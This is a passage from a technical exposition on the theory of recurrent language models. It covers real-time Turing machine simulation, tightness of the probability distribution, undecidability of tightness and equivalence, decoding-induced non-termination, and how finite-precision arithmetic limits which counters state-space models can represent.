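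With this change, the machines can generate languages that no PCFG can. The doubling machine from the second section took empty steps while it doubled its markers, but a real-time version can emit letters during that work. It starts by emitting two $a$'s and putting one marker on a stack. It then either stops or empties the stack, with probability ½ each. While emptying it, the machine emits two $a$'s for each marker it removes and puts two markers on the other stack. Each pass doubles the length of the string, so $a^{2^k}$ has probability $2^{-k}$. (The moves have to depend on the tops of both stacks, as in the usual definition of a 2PDA.)

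### One update per symbol

Nowak and colleagues' theorem about networks with empty steps covers machines without empty steps as a special case, so they infer that real-time networks can simulate these machines. But the network in that theorem takes several updates for each move of the machine and emits $\varepsilon$ during the extra ones, even if the machine never takes an empty step.

The paper's introduction describes real-time models as performing a constant number of steps per symbol. The inference is sound if that allows a few silent updates between symbols, but an ordinary Elman language model updates its hidden state exactly once per symbol.

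The result also holds for these models, but it needs a different construction, which is not in the paper. To simulate a real-time deterministic Turing machine, the network stores the tape to the left of the head as a number $L$ and the tape to the right as a number $R$, using the stack encoding from the last section. It also has an indicator for each pair of a state and a symbol under the head. Each of these quantities can be a sum or difference of several neurons, because the next update starts with a linear function that can combine them. The network therefore doesn't need a separate step to copy results back.

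For each combination of state, symbol under the head and incoming symbol, one group of neurons carries out the machine's move. A large negative input sets the neurons of all other groups to zero. If the head moves left, the group pushes the written symbol onto $R$ and computes

$$L' = f(10L - 1) - f(10L - 2) + f(10L - 3),$$

where $f$ is the saturated sigmoid. This removes the top symbol of $L$, whichever it is. The same update finds the new symbol under the head, which is 1 if $f(10L-2) = 1$.

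For example, a Turing machine can generate the palindromes from the last section by writing 0s and 1s as it moves right, then turning around when it emits $x$. After $ab$, $L$ is 0.31. When $x$ arrives, the new value of $L$ is $f(2.1) - f(1.1) + f(0.1) = 0.1$. Since $f(1.1) = 1$, the head is on a 1, so the network can immediately give $b$ probability one.

After a 2PDA pops a symbol, its next-symbol distribution depends on the symbol underneath, so the network also has to read the second digit of the stack in the same update. If the top symbol is 1, it can do this with $f(10(10L - 3) - 2)$.

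### How powerful these machines are

Nowak and colleagues prove that real-time deterministic machines are weaker than probabilistic Turing machines using the Poisson distribution with $\lambda = 1$, where $p(a^k) = 1/(e\,k!)$. These probabilities are irrational, but a real-time deterministic machine gives every string a rational probability, because it multiplies finitely many rational numbers.

This only shows that the machines can't produce certain numbers, and a real-time sparsemax network with rational weights can't produce them either. Softmax networks can produce irrational probabilities. For example, scores of 1 for $a$ and 0 for EOS give $a$ the probability $e/(e+1)$.

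Nowak and colleagues cite Arnold Rosenberg (1967) for two results on real-time recognition. Turing machines can recognise some languages in real time that are not context-free, but some context-free languages are too hard for any Turing machine to recognise in real time. Michael Rabin had shown in 1963 that a second tape makes real-time machines more powerful. According to *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), Stål Aanderaa extended this in 1974 by proving that for every $k$, some language takes $k+1$ tapes to recognise in real time. Multiplying two $N$-bit numbers digit by digit as they arrive is also too slow for real time, because a multitape machine needs at least on the order of $N \log N$ steps.

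Aanderaa's theorem carries over to language models. Suppose a machine emits symbols uniformly at random, runs a recogniser on them, and stops with positive probability only when the recogniser accepts. The machine's support is the recogniser's language. If a deterministic real-time machine with $k$ tapes had the same support, we could use it to recognise that language with $k$ tapes. Each additional tape therefore allows new language models.

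A network can simulate a machine with any number of tapes, because each tape only requires another pair of numbers like $L$ and $R$ and some extra neurons. The lower bound of Nowak and colleagues, whose Turing machine has one working tape, therefore extends to real-time deterministic machines with any number of tapes.

### A neuron that halves

Even with more tapes, these machines do not capture all real-time networks. The following example, which is not in the paper, reuses the halving neuron from the last section, whose value after $n$ symbols is $h_n = 2^{-(n+1)}$. This value is now the probability of stopping instead of the probability of emitting $a$. The score of EOS is $h$ and the score of $a$ is $1-h$, which sparsemax leaves unchanged. The network generates $a^n$ with probability

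$$p(a^n) = 2^{-(n+1)} \prod_{k=1}^{n} \left(1 - 2^{-k}\right).$$

| String | Chance of stopping after it | Probability of the string |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $a$ | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| $aa$ | 1/8 | 3/64 |
| $aaa$ | 1/16 | 21/1024 |

A deterministic machine has only finitely many next-symbol distributions, one for each combination of state and visible symbols. But this language model has a different stopping probability after every prefix. A deterministic machine would have to match every one of these probabilities, since $p(\varepsilon)$ fixes the first, $p(a)$ fixes the second, and so on. It therefore can't define this language model, even if it takes empty steps.

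The same argument applies to the PFSA for $ab^nc$, where the chance of $c$ changes with every $b$. Nowak and colleagues compare deterministic Turing machines with rational probabilities to non-deterministic PFSAs. Neither class contains the other. For example, a deterministic Turing machine can generate $a^nb^n$ with probability $2^{-(n+1)}$, but a PFSA can't.

Random choices between moves don't help a real-time machine represent the halving neuron. Let $M$ be a common denominator of all the machine's probabilities. Every path that yields $a^n$ has $n$ moves, so $p(a^n)$ is a whole number divided by $M^{n+2}$. The power of two in this denominator grows linearly with $n$, but for the halving neuron, $p(a^n)$ in lowest terms has the denominator $2^{(n+1)(n+2)/2}$, whose exponent grows quadratically. The network avoids this limit because its probabilities come from a hidden value that gains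 a digit with every symbol, not from a fixed table.

No PCFG defines this language model either. Its generating function $G(z) = \sum_n p(a^n)z^n$ satisfies

$$G(z) = \frac{1 - \tfrac{z}{2}\,G(\tfrac{z}{2})}{2 - z}.$$

The denominator makes $G$ infinite at $z = 2$. Because $G(z/2)$ appears on the right, $G$ is also infinite at 4, 8, 16 and so on. The generating function of a PCFG is algebraic, and an algebraic function can be infinite at only finitely many points.

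A PTM with empty steps can generate the distribution by flipping $n+1$ coins after $n$ letters and stopping if they all land heads. The halving network isn't tight, as the next section explains, but a tight version is also hard to match. Changing the stopping probability from $h$ to $(1+h)/2$ makes the network tight, and the arguments about deterministic and real-time machines still work.

### Context-free distributions in real time

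Real-time networks can represent some context-free distributions exactly. One example is the PCFG for nested brackets of $k$ types, in which $S$ becomes $(_i\, S\, )_i\, S$ with probability $p/k$ for each type $i$, and the empty string with probability $1-p$. After any prefix, the next symbol is an opening bracket of type $i$ with probability $p/k$. With probability $1-p$, the grammar closes the most recent open bracket, or stops if none is open. A machine with one stack can generate this distribution without empty steps, so a real-time network can too. A string with $n$ pairs of brackets has probability $(p/k)^n(1-p)^{n+1}$. Unlike the networks of Hewitt and colleagues, this one handles brackets of any depth, but the numerical precision it needs grows linearly with the depth.

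The brackets make this easy because they show how the grammar derived the string. Strings from the Catalan grammar, $S \to SS \mid a$ with each rule at probability ½, do not show their derivations. The probability of stopping after $a^n$ is $p(a^n)$ divided by the total probability of all strings at least that long, which equals $\tfrac{1}{2n}$.

No real-time Elman network with rational weights, a linear output layer and sparsemax can produce these probabilities. If $M$ is now a common denominator of the weights and initial values, the denominators of the hidden values have only prime factors that divide $M$. With two possible outputs, sparsemax can add at most a factor of 2 to the denominator. But the denominator of $\tfrac{1}{2n}$ is divisible by $n$, which can be any prime. Softmax also fails, because the scores would have to differ by $\log(2n-1)$, which is irrational for $n > 1$.

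The result changes if the network can divide its hidden state by the sum of the entries, as in one of the constructions by Svete and colleagues. Two ReLU neurons are then enough. The first, $s$, starts at 0 and is 1 after every symbol. The second, $c$, starts at 1 and is updated by $c_t = \text{ReLU}(c_{t-1} + 2s_{t-1})$. After $n \ge 1$ symbols, $s = 1$ and $c = 2n-1$. Dividing each by their sum gives EOS probability $\tfrac{1}{2n}$ and $a$ probability $1 - \tfrac{1}{2n}$.

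Nowak and colleagues leave open exactly which language models real-time networks with rational weights can represent. The answer depends on the output function as well as on the precision and the number of steps.

### An upper bound from computing time

Counting the operations a real-time network performs gives a tighter upper bound than PTMs. With rational weights and the activation functions from the first section, the network needs at most linear precision, so the update at step $t$ takes $O(t)$ bit operations and processing $n$ symbols takes $O(n^2)$. Computing sparsemax, or softmax to a chosen accuracy, adds only polynomial work. The next-symbol probabilities of any language model that a real-time network represents can therefore be computed in polynomial time.

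This excludes some distributions whose string weights are easy to compute, as *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) proves under a standard assumption. Its example uses Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". Deciding whether some assignment of values makes a formula true is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. The valid strings consist of an encoded formula followed by an assignment that satisfies it, and a valid string $x$ has weight $(1/3)^{|x|+1}$. Computing a string's weight only requires checking the assignment.

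The next-symbol probabilities are much harder to compute. Given a formula $\phi$ with $j$ variables, Lin and colleagues build a formula $\phi'$ with $j+1$. An assignment satisfies $\phi'$ if all its values are 0, or if the first value is 1 and the others satisfy $\phi$. Suppose $\phi$ is "$v_1$ or not $v_2$". Its solutions are 00, 10 and 11, so the solutions of $\phi'$ are 000, 100, 110 and 111. These all have the same length and hence the same weight, so the next symbol after the encoding of $\phi'$ is 1 with probability ¾. If $\phi$ has $s$ solutions, this probability is $s/(s+1)$, which is positive exactly when $\phi$ is satisfiable. A model that could compute it efficiently would solve the satisfiability problem.

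For a fixed network, this contradicts the assumption that P ≠ NP. Lin and colleagues make the stronger assumption that NP is not contained in P/poly, the class of problems that efficient algorithms can solve with a polynomially long hint for each input length. Their theorem therefore also covers models whose parameters grow polynomially with the length of the string, however much computation went into training them. It does not extend to exponentially large models because they could store all the answers.

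Lin and colleagues note that irrational probabilities would give a simpler proof, but one that "exposes only a trivial weakness" of these models. This objection also applies to the Poisson example.

These probabilities are also hard to approximate. Adding variables to $\phi'$ can make the chance of 0 as small as we like when $\phi$ is satisfiable, but leaves it at 1 when $\phi$ is not. With eight added variables instead of one, the chance is at most 1/129 in the satisfiable case, so an estimate within a factor of ten would show whether $\phi$ is satisfiable. Lin and colleagues prove that no efficient method, even a randomized one, can approximate these probabilities within any constant factor. A modified example in which every string has positive probability is just as hard, so the result does not depend on softmax being unable to produce zeros.

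*Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves a related result assuming only P ≠ NP. For some efficient model and some easily checked condition on strings, no efficient autoregressive model has as its support exactly the strings that meet the condition and are in the first model's support.

Lin and colleagues restrict their theorems to tight models, and the theorems would fail without this restriction. An efficient model can emit 0 or 1 with probability ⅓ each at every step. With the remaining probability, it stops if the string so far is a formula followed by a solution, and otherwise emits a third symbol and continues forever. This model gives every valid string $x$ exactly its weight, $(1/3)^{|x|+1}$. Rescaling the weights to add up to one is hard because the next-symbol probabilities must then reflect how many solutions are still possible.

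Scoring whole strings is much easier for a recurrent network. Lin and colleagues describe a network for formulas made of three-variable clauses. It has one hidden unit per possible clause, so its size grows with the length of the string. A unit turns on when its clause appears in the formula and off when the assignment satisfies it. The string is valid if no unit is on at the end.

The next-symbol probabilities are easy to compute if we can efficiently compute the total probability of all strings up to a given one in alphabetical order. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) explains that strings with the same prefix are adjacent in this order, so the probability of a prefix is the difference between two such totals. Dividing the probability of each prefix by that of the prefix one symbol shorter gives the next-symbol probabilities. In Lin and colleagues' example, computing these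 totals would mean counting solutions.

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) points out that even when a model's next-symbol probabilities are easy to compute, it can be hard to find the most probable complete string or to condition exactly on a property of the whole string.

A model can also avoid this limit by generating hidden symbols, as in chain-of-thought reasoning. Lin and colleagues construct a model that first writes a hidden assignment and then a visible formula that the assignment satisfies. Its support is the set of satisfiable formulas, although each step is easy to compute. Finding the probability of a given formula, however, requires summing over all the hidden assignments. Hidden symbols that come after the visible string do not let the model represent anything more.

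## Does every recurrent language model define a probability distribution, and can that be decided?

Some recurrent networks do not define a probability distribution over finite strings. Their next-symbol probabilities sum to one after every prefix, but they have a positive probability of never ending the string. A short proof shows that many common networks end the string with probability one, and so do define a distribution. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary ReLU network defines one.

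### Probability on infinite strings

Suppose a network generates strings over the single letter $a$, and let $s_n$ be the probability that it stops after $n$ symbols, given that it has generated them. The probability that it generates more than $n$ symbols is $(1-s_0)(1-s_1)\cdots(1-s_n)$, and the strings of length at most $n$ together have the remaining probability. If the product tends to zero as $n$ grows, the probabilities of all finite strings sum to 1 and the model is tight. If it tends to a positive number, the network generates symbols forever with that probability.

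The halving neuron from the last section has $s_n = 2^{-(n+1)}$.

| Symbols so far | Chance of stopping | Chance of still running afterwards | Total for strings up to this length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 0.3281 | 0.6719 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 0.3076 | 0.6924 |
| 9 | 1/1024 | 0.2891 | 0.7109 |

In the limit, the finite strings receive

$$1 - \prod_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(1 - 2^{-k}\right) \approx 0.711,$$

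and the network emits $a$ forever with probability 0.289.

Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, give an exact test for tightness and credit it to Meister and colleagues. With several letters, the stopping probability depends on the prefix, so let $s_n$ be its average over all prefixes of length $n$, weighted by their probabilities. The model is tight if and only if some $s_n$ is 1 or the sum $s_0 + s_1 + s_2 + \cdots$ is infinite.

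Since $1 - x \le e^{-x}$, the chance that the network is still running after step $n$ is at most $e^{-(s_0 + \cdots + s_n)}$, which tends to zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, then from some point on the remaining terms add up to less than ½. Unless some $s_n$ is 1, the network reaches that point with positive probability, and from there it runs forever with probability at least ½. For the halving neuron, the sum is 1, so the network has a positive probability of running forever.

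A positive stopping probability after every prefix is therefore not enough. Du and colleagues describe a ReLU network that counts symbols by adding 1 for each, and uses the count as the score of $a$, with a score of 0 for EOS. After $n$ symbols, it stops with probability $1/(e^n+1)$, and its finite strings have a total probability of about 0.702. If we replace ReLU with the softplus function $\log(1+e^x)$ and no longer add 1, the hidden value grows logarithmically and the stopping probability becomes $1/(n+2)$. These probabilities have an infinite sum, so this network is tight. It gives $a^n$ probability $\frac{1}{(n+1)(n+2)}$, so its strings are finite with probability 1 but have infinite average length.

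A model can be tight without having a positive stopping probability after every prefix. One example is a model that stops with probability 0.1 after an odd number of symbols and never stops after an even number.

### Which models are always tight

Du and colleagues prove that a PFSA is tight exactly when every state it can reach can also lead to a stop. The chance that such an automaton is still running shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, for the reason given in the earlier comparison with the Catalan grammar. Their example of a PFSA that leaks probability is a bigram model that starts with $a$. After $a$, it emits $a$ with probability 0.7, emits $b$ with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.1. After $b$, it can only emit another $b$, so it never stops.

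To compute the total probability of the finite strings, we delete the states that cannot lead to a stop and add up the transition matrices for the remaining states to get a matrix $P$. The total is $\lambda^\top(I-P)^{-1}\rho$, where $\lambda$ and $\rho$ contain the starting and stopping probabilities. In the example this is $0.1/(1-0.7) = \tfrac13$. An $n$-gram model that takes its probabilities from corpus counts is always tight, because each of its states occurs in a training string that ended.

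Recurrent networks with a bounded activation function, such as tanh or the sigmoid, are tight if they use softmax with finite scores, because bounded hidden values give bounded scores. If all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, EOS has probability at least $e^{-2B}/(|\Sigma|+1)$ after every prefix, so the probability that the string has not ended shrinks exponentially with its length. Du and colleagues use the same idea to prove that transformers of fixed depth are tight.

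The theorem requires softmax. The halving neuron's values lie between 0 and ½, but with sparsemax the model's stopping probability can still approach zero. With softmax and the same scores, the stopping probability would never fall below $1/(1+e) \approx 0.27$.

Du and colleagues prove that a softmax network with unbounded activations such as ReLU is tight if its hidden state grows slowly enough. Let $k$ be the largest distance between the output weights of EOS and those of any other symbol. The network is tight if, for all large $t$, the length of the hidden vector after $t$ symbols is at most $(\log t)/k$. No symbol's score can then exceed that of EOS by more than $\log t$, so the stopping probability is at least $1/(1+|\Sigma|t)$, and these terms have an infinite sum. If the gap were $2\log t$, the stopping probability could fall like $1/t^2$, and the network could leak. Fast growth does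 not cause a leak if it favours EOS, as in the counting network from the first section.

Training doesn't always prevent leaks. Chen, Gilroy and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent Neural Networks as Weighted Language Recognizers*, describe a two-layer ReLU network for a corpus that contains only the string $a$. The first layer counts the symbols, and the second outputs the amount by which the count exceeds a threshold, which is used as the score of $a$. On the training string the second layer is always 0, so the network gives $a$ and EOS probability ½ each. The gradient is zero, and no small change to the weights improves the fit. But on longer strings the score of $a$ grows with every symbol, and about 15% of the probability leaks.

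### Decoding rules that drop the stop symbol

Even a tight network can run forever if the decoding method doesn't sample from its full next-symbol distribution. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable symbol, and beam search keeps a fixed number of the most probable prefixes. Top-$k$ sampling draws from the $k$ most probable symbols, and nucleus sampling from the smallest set of top symbols whose total probability exceeds a threshold. All of these can exclude EOS. Suppose a network emits $a$ with probability 0.6 and stops with probability 0.4 at every step. It is tight and its strings average 1.5 letters, but greedy decoding always picks $a$ and never stops.

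Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, call a tight model "consistent". They call a decoding rule consistent with respect to a tight model if applying it to that model produces infinite strings with probability zero. They construct a tight tanh network that always ranks EOS last. With this network, any decoding rule that excludes at least the lowest-ranked symbol generates forever with probability one.

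In 2020 they also tested trained networks on sentences from Wikipedia. They gave each network the first ten tokens of a sentence to continue and counted the continuations that reached 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the length of the longest training sequence.

| Decoding rule | Elman network with tanh | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the full distribution | 0% | 0% |
| Greedy | 12.35% | 1.53% |
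| Beam search with 2 prefixes | 1.38% | 0.07% |
| Top-2 sampling | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.2 | 0.06% | 0.13% |

For a small GPT-2 transformer, greedy decoding reached a 500-token limit in 37.91% of cases. Reaching the limit does not prove that a continuation would never end. But under greedy decoding, each hidden state of a recurrent network determines the next, so a network with finitely many hidden states must either stop or repeat a cycle forever. One of the LSTM's continuations repeated "The One" over and over.

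Welleck and colleagues propose two remedies. For top-$k$ and nucleus sampling, they always keep EOS among the candidates. This never lowers the probability of EOS, so a network with bounded hidden states still stops with probability 1. For greedy decoding and beam search, they change the output layer so that the probability of EOS rises with every symbol and is at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^{t+1}$ after $t$ symbols. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this bound passes ½ after about 700 symbols, and greedy decoding must then choose EOS. No continuation reached the length limit with this setting. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the bound reaches ½ only after about 6,900 symbols, and 0.18% of the LSTM's continuations reached the limit.

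With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the change made the LSTM's predictions slightly worse, raising its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 178 to 186. For GPT-2, a similar change removed all the overlong continuations but raised perplexity from 20.9 to 27.3.

### Why no algorithm can test for tightness

Chen and colleagues study one-layer ReLU networks that have rational weights and a softmax and update once per symbol. They ask which properties an algorithm could determine from the network's weights. The table compares their answers with those for PFSAs with rational weights.

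| Question | ReLU networks | Tight ReLU networks | PFSAs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model tight? | Undecidable | Yes by definition | Polynomial time |
| Are two models weakly equivalent? | Undecidable | Undecidable | Polynomial time |
| Is there an equivalent model of a given smaller size? | Undecidable | Undecidable | Decidable |
| Does any string have a probability above $c$? | Undecidable | Decidable; NP-complete for strings of polynomial length | Decidable, NP-hard |

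All the undecidable cases follow from the simulation of Turing machines. A real-time network updates only once per symbol, but it can keep computing as long as the string continues. Over a one-letter alphabet the symbols carry no information, so the network can ignore them and run a Turing machine $M$ on an empty tape. Chen and colleagues replace each saturated-sigmoid neuron in Siegelmann and Sontag's network with a difference of two ReLU neurons. One of these differences is a halting signal, which is 1 at the step when $M$ halts and 0 at all other steps.

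Three added neurons make tightness depend on the signal. One counts the updates, so it holds $n+1$ after $n$ symbols. Another switches on when the signal arrives and stays on. The third grows by 3 at every step after that. The score of $a$ is the count, and the score of EOS is the third neuron's value minus the count.

- If $M$ never halts, the network stops after $n$ symbols with probability $1/(1+e^{2(n+1)})$. The finite strings have a total probability of about 0.14.
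- If $M$ halts, the score of EOS eventually grows by 2 per symbol and the score of $a$ by only 1. The stopping probability tends to one, so the network is tight.

An algorithm that decides tightness would therefore solve the halting problem. No algorithm can even estimate the total to within 0.4 in every case, because it could then tell 0.14 from 1, which would also solve the halting problem.

### Equivalence and minimisation

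The proof that equivalence is undecidable uses a network that gives $a$ the score 0 and uses the halting signal as the score of EOS. If $M$ never halts, both scores are always 0 and $p(a^n) = 2^{-(n+1)}$. If $M$ halts, EOS has probability $e/(1+e) \approx 0.73$ at one step. So the network is equivalent to one that always gives both symbols probability ½ if and only if $M$ never halts. The network with constant probabilities needs no neurons, so it is also undecidable whether a network has an equivalent with fewer neurons.

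In both cases the stopping probability is at least ½, so these questions are undecidable even for tight networks. The proof also works with the saturated sigmoid, although every softmax network with that activation is tight.

The second network is also a one-state PFSA. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, prove that it is undecidable in general whether a PFSA and a ReLU network are equivalent. Researchers who extract an automaton from a network therefore have no general method to confirm that the two match exactly. But if the network is tight, an algorithm can approximate the largest difference between the probabilities the two models give any one string. It lists strings until the rest have almost no total probability under either model, then compares the two models' probabilities for each listed string.

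An algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether two PFSAs are equivalent. *On the Complexity of the Equivalence Problem for Probabilistic Automata* (Kiefer, Murawski and colleagues, 2011) credits Wen-Guey Tzeng with the first such algorithm. Two automata with $N$ states in total are equivalent if they agree on every string of fewer than $N$ symbols. Automata A and B, which we compared when defining equivalence, have three states in total and agree on $\varepsilon$, $a$ and $aa$, so they agree on every string.

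With larger alphabets there may be exponentially many strings, but linear algebra lets us avoid checking them all. Each prefix gives a vector of $N$ numbers, the weights of the two automata's states after that prefix. If this vector is a linear combination of the vectors for prefixes already examined, we can ignore all continuations of the new prefix. At most $N$ prefixes remain.

Chen and colleagues say that equivalence is undecidable for non-deterministic weighted automata, but the theorem they cite concerns a different kind of machine.

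Minimising automata is harder. Kiefer and Wachter (2014), in *Stability and Complexity of Minimising Probabilistic Automata*, show that we can minimise an automaton in polynomial time if the result may have any real weights, including negative ones. If the weights must remain probabilities, the problem is NP-hard, but it can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory. Their automata accept each string with some probability and are normalised differently from PFSAs. The smaller automaton might need irrational probabilities, so we cannot simply guess one and test it for equivalence. Minimisation is fast for deterministic PFSAs.

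Zhao (2026), in *Local Optimality Does Not Compose*, considers the related problem of fitting an automaton with at most $K$ states to a finite list of exact acceptance probabilities. This problem is as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

### The most probable string

The network that tests for tightness also shows that we cannot decide whether any string has a probability above a given number $c$. If $M$ never halts, no string has a probability above 0.12. If $M$ halts after $T$ steps, the string $a^{3T+5}$ has a probability of at least 0.25. (The paper's proof prints the exponent as $3T-5$.)

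If we know that the network is tight, we can decide whether any string has probability greater than $c$. We list the strings one by one and add up their probabilities. If a string's probability exceeds $c$, the answer is yes. If the total exceeds $1-c$ before we find such a string, the answer is no, because less than $c$ is left for all the remaining strings. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* uses a similar rule to find the most probable output of a hidden Markov model, ending the search when the remaining probability is smaller than that of the best string so far.

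This search can take an extremely long time. In a tight network built from a machine that halts after $T$ steps, the most probable string has more than $T$ symbols. If some computable function of a network's size bounded the length of its most probable string, we could use it to bound the running time of every halting Turing machine, which would solve the halting problem.

The problem is NP-complete if we consider only strings whose length is at most a fixed polynomial in the size of the network. Chen and colleagues prove this using systems of linear constraints on variables that can be 0 or 1. Their network emits a value for each variable, choosing 0 or 1 with almost equal probability. It then stops with probability $(d+1)/(k+2)$, where $d$ is the number of the $k$ constraints that these values satisfy. The most probable string is the one that satisfies the most constraints. The same construction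 shows that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the highest probability.

The most probable string of a deterministic PFSA is easy to find because each string has one path, so we only need the most probable path. A recurrent network also has one path per string, but it may reach exponentially many hidden states. The problem is difficult for a non-deterministic PFSA because a string's probability is a sum over many paths. *Parsing Inside-Out* proves that finding the most probable string of a given length is NP-complete for hidden Markov models, using logical formulas made of three-variable clauses. The model makes a hidden choice of one clause, then emits a string that proposes a true term for every clause and a value for every variable. Only the proposal for the chosen clause is guaranteed to be correct. A string whose proposals are all correct can come from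 every choice of clause, so it has the highest possible probability.

### How much precision undecidability requires

All four questions are undecidable even for networks with logarithmic precision, so the results don't depend on the long fractions in Siegelmann and Sontag's network. Minsky proved that a machine with two counters can simulate any Turing machine. A ReLU network can store each counter in a neuron and test it for zero, as in the network for $a^nb^n$. The counters grow at most linearly, as do the values of the three extra neurons in the test for tightness. The extension to logarithmic precision is not in the paper by Chen and colleagues.

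Alsmann and Lange (2025) similarly prove, in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, that it is undecidable whether a state-space model accepts any string, with either unlimited or logarithmic precision. In their proof, the string spells out a supposed run of a two-counter machine, and the model checks every step instead of running the machine itself.

The problem becomes decidable with a fixed number of bits per value, because the model then has finitely many states. For diagonal models it is then PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. If the string may be at most $n$ symbols long, the problem is NP-complete, where polynomial time is measured in $n$ and the size of the model.

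## How does the arithmetic of real hardware change the answer?

A chip stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so after every addition or multiplication it must round the exact result to a number it can store. Proofs about recurrent networks often use exact numbers and treat this rounding as a small error at the end. In *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models*, Nowak and colleagues show that this simplification can give the wrong answer, because the rounding rule helps determine which languages a network can recognise.

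Earlier sections explained why exact fractions lead to Turing machines and a fixed number of bits leads to finite automata. But even two number formats with the same number of bits can differ in which languages they let a network represent.

### A counter in four number systems

Nowak and colleagues describe a system of arithmetic by the numbers it contains, its operations, and its rule for results it cannot store. A counter that adds 1 at every step behaves differently depending on that rule.

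| Number system | If a result does not fit | The counter | Does grouping matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | Cannot happen | Grows forever | No |
| 32-bit floating point | Rounds to the nearest number, or to infinity if too large | Stays at 16,777,216 | Yes |
| Signed 8-bit integers, clamped | Becomes the largest or smallest number | Stays at 127 | Yes |
| Unsigned 8-bit integers, wrapping | Starts again from 0 | Returns to 0 after 255 | No |

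The floating-point counter gets stuck because $2^{24} + 1$ needs 25 significant bits, one more than the format has. The sum rounds to $2^{24}$, so $(1 + 2^{24}) - 2^{24}$ equals 0, while $1 + (2^{24} - 2^{24})$ equals 1. Overflow has a similar effect. If $M$ is the largest 32-bit floating-point number, $(M + M) - M$ is infinite, but $M + (M - M)$ is $M$. (Nowak and colleagues use $(M + 1) - 1$ as their example, but $M + 1$ rounds to $M$, not to infinity.)

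Grouping matters in practice because of how hardware runs linear recurrent networks, whose new state is a linear function of the old one, with coefficients that can depend on the input. Linearity lets a chip process a sequence in parallel (Siems, Carstensen et al., *DeltaProduct*, 2025), merging several updates into one before applying them. Merging doesn't change the result in exact arithmetic, but it can in 32-bit floating point. A counter at $2^{24}$ stays there if the chip adds 1 twice, but moves to $2^{24} + 2$ if the chip merges the two updates and adds 2.

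A theorem about a recurrent network has to fix the order of operations. Nowak and colleagues require the same order within every update and require each update to finish before the next starts.

### State changes and cycles

Each input symbol acts as a function from hidden states to hidden states, and a string applies the functions of its symbols in order. The transition monoid of a network is the set of all functions that strings can produce, including the one that leaves every state unchanged, which the empty string produces.

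For example, an automaton that tracks whether it has read an even number of $a$'s has two such functions, one that leaves each state unchanged and one that swaps the two states. An automaton that remembers whether the last symbol was $a$ or $b$ has three, one that leaves each state unchanged, one that sends every state to the $a$ state, and one that sends every state to the $b$ state.

We can tell these automata apart by feeding them the same string over and over. Each has finitely many states, so the state after each repetition eventually follows a cycle. The parity automaton can alternate between two states, but the last-symbol automaton always settles into one.

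In a network with several layers, each layer reads the output of the layer below, so the lower layer's state helps choose which function the upper layer applies. The upper layer never affects the lower one. Algebraists call this arrangement a cascade. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that a cascade of two kinds of parts can simulate any finite automaton. One kind is the flip-flop, which stores a bit until something overwrites it. The other kind is reversible, and its simplest examples are counters modulo a prime number. If a language requires a counter modulo 3 and no single layer can supply one, adding layers doesn't help.

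### One network, two kinds of arithmetic

Nowak and colleagues apply this to diagonal state-space models, in which each hidden value $z$ changes separately according to the rule

$$z' = \text{round}(\text{round}(az) + b).$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ depend on the input but not on the other hidden values in the same layer. In Mamba, the best-known model of this kind, the multiplier $a$ is never negative.

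In floating-point arithmetic, if $a \ge 0$, the update preserves order, so a larger $z$ never leads to a smaller $z'$. Rounding also preserves order, and so does any sequence of such updates. When a string is repeated, the value after each repetition can therefore only move in the direction of its first change or stay the same. Since there are finitely many floating-point values, it eventually stops changing. The next layer then receives the same inputs in every repetition, so it also settles, and so on up the network. Because the state cannot keep alternating between two values, the network cannot tell whether a count is even, however many layers it has.

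Negative multipliers let a layer track parity. Multiplying by $-1$ is exact in floating point, so the layer can keep a value that starts at 1 and changes sign with every $a$. An update with a negative multiplier reverses order, and two such updates preserve it, so one layer can have cycles of length at most two. Each additional layer can at most double the length, and no number of layers can count modulo 3. Two layers can count modulo 4 if the second changes sign only when an $a$ arrives while the first is negative, like a carry in binary addition.

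With unsigned integers that wrap around, the network can track parity without negative multipliers. Take 4-bit integers, which run from 0 to 15. The state starts at 15, the multiplier is always 1, and each $a$ adds 8. The state then alternates between 15 and 7. If each $a$ adds 4 instead, the state cycles through 15, 3, 7 and 11, so a single layer counts modulo 4.

Nowak and colleagues write in their abstract that such a network can implement every counter with an even modulus, but they prove in their appendix that only powers of two work. With $p$-bit integers, the update is $z' = az + b$ modulo $2^p$. If $a$ is even, repeating the update eventually sends every state to the same value, so it cannot count. If $a$ is odd, the update is reversible. The reversible updates form a group of size $2^{2p-1}$, so every cycle length is a power of two. Counting modulo 6 would need a cycle length divisible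 by three.

Integer software for machine learning commonly clamps hidden values rather than wrapping them. Clamping preserves order, so the argument about floating point also applies, and the network again cannot represent parity.

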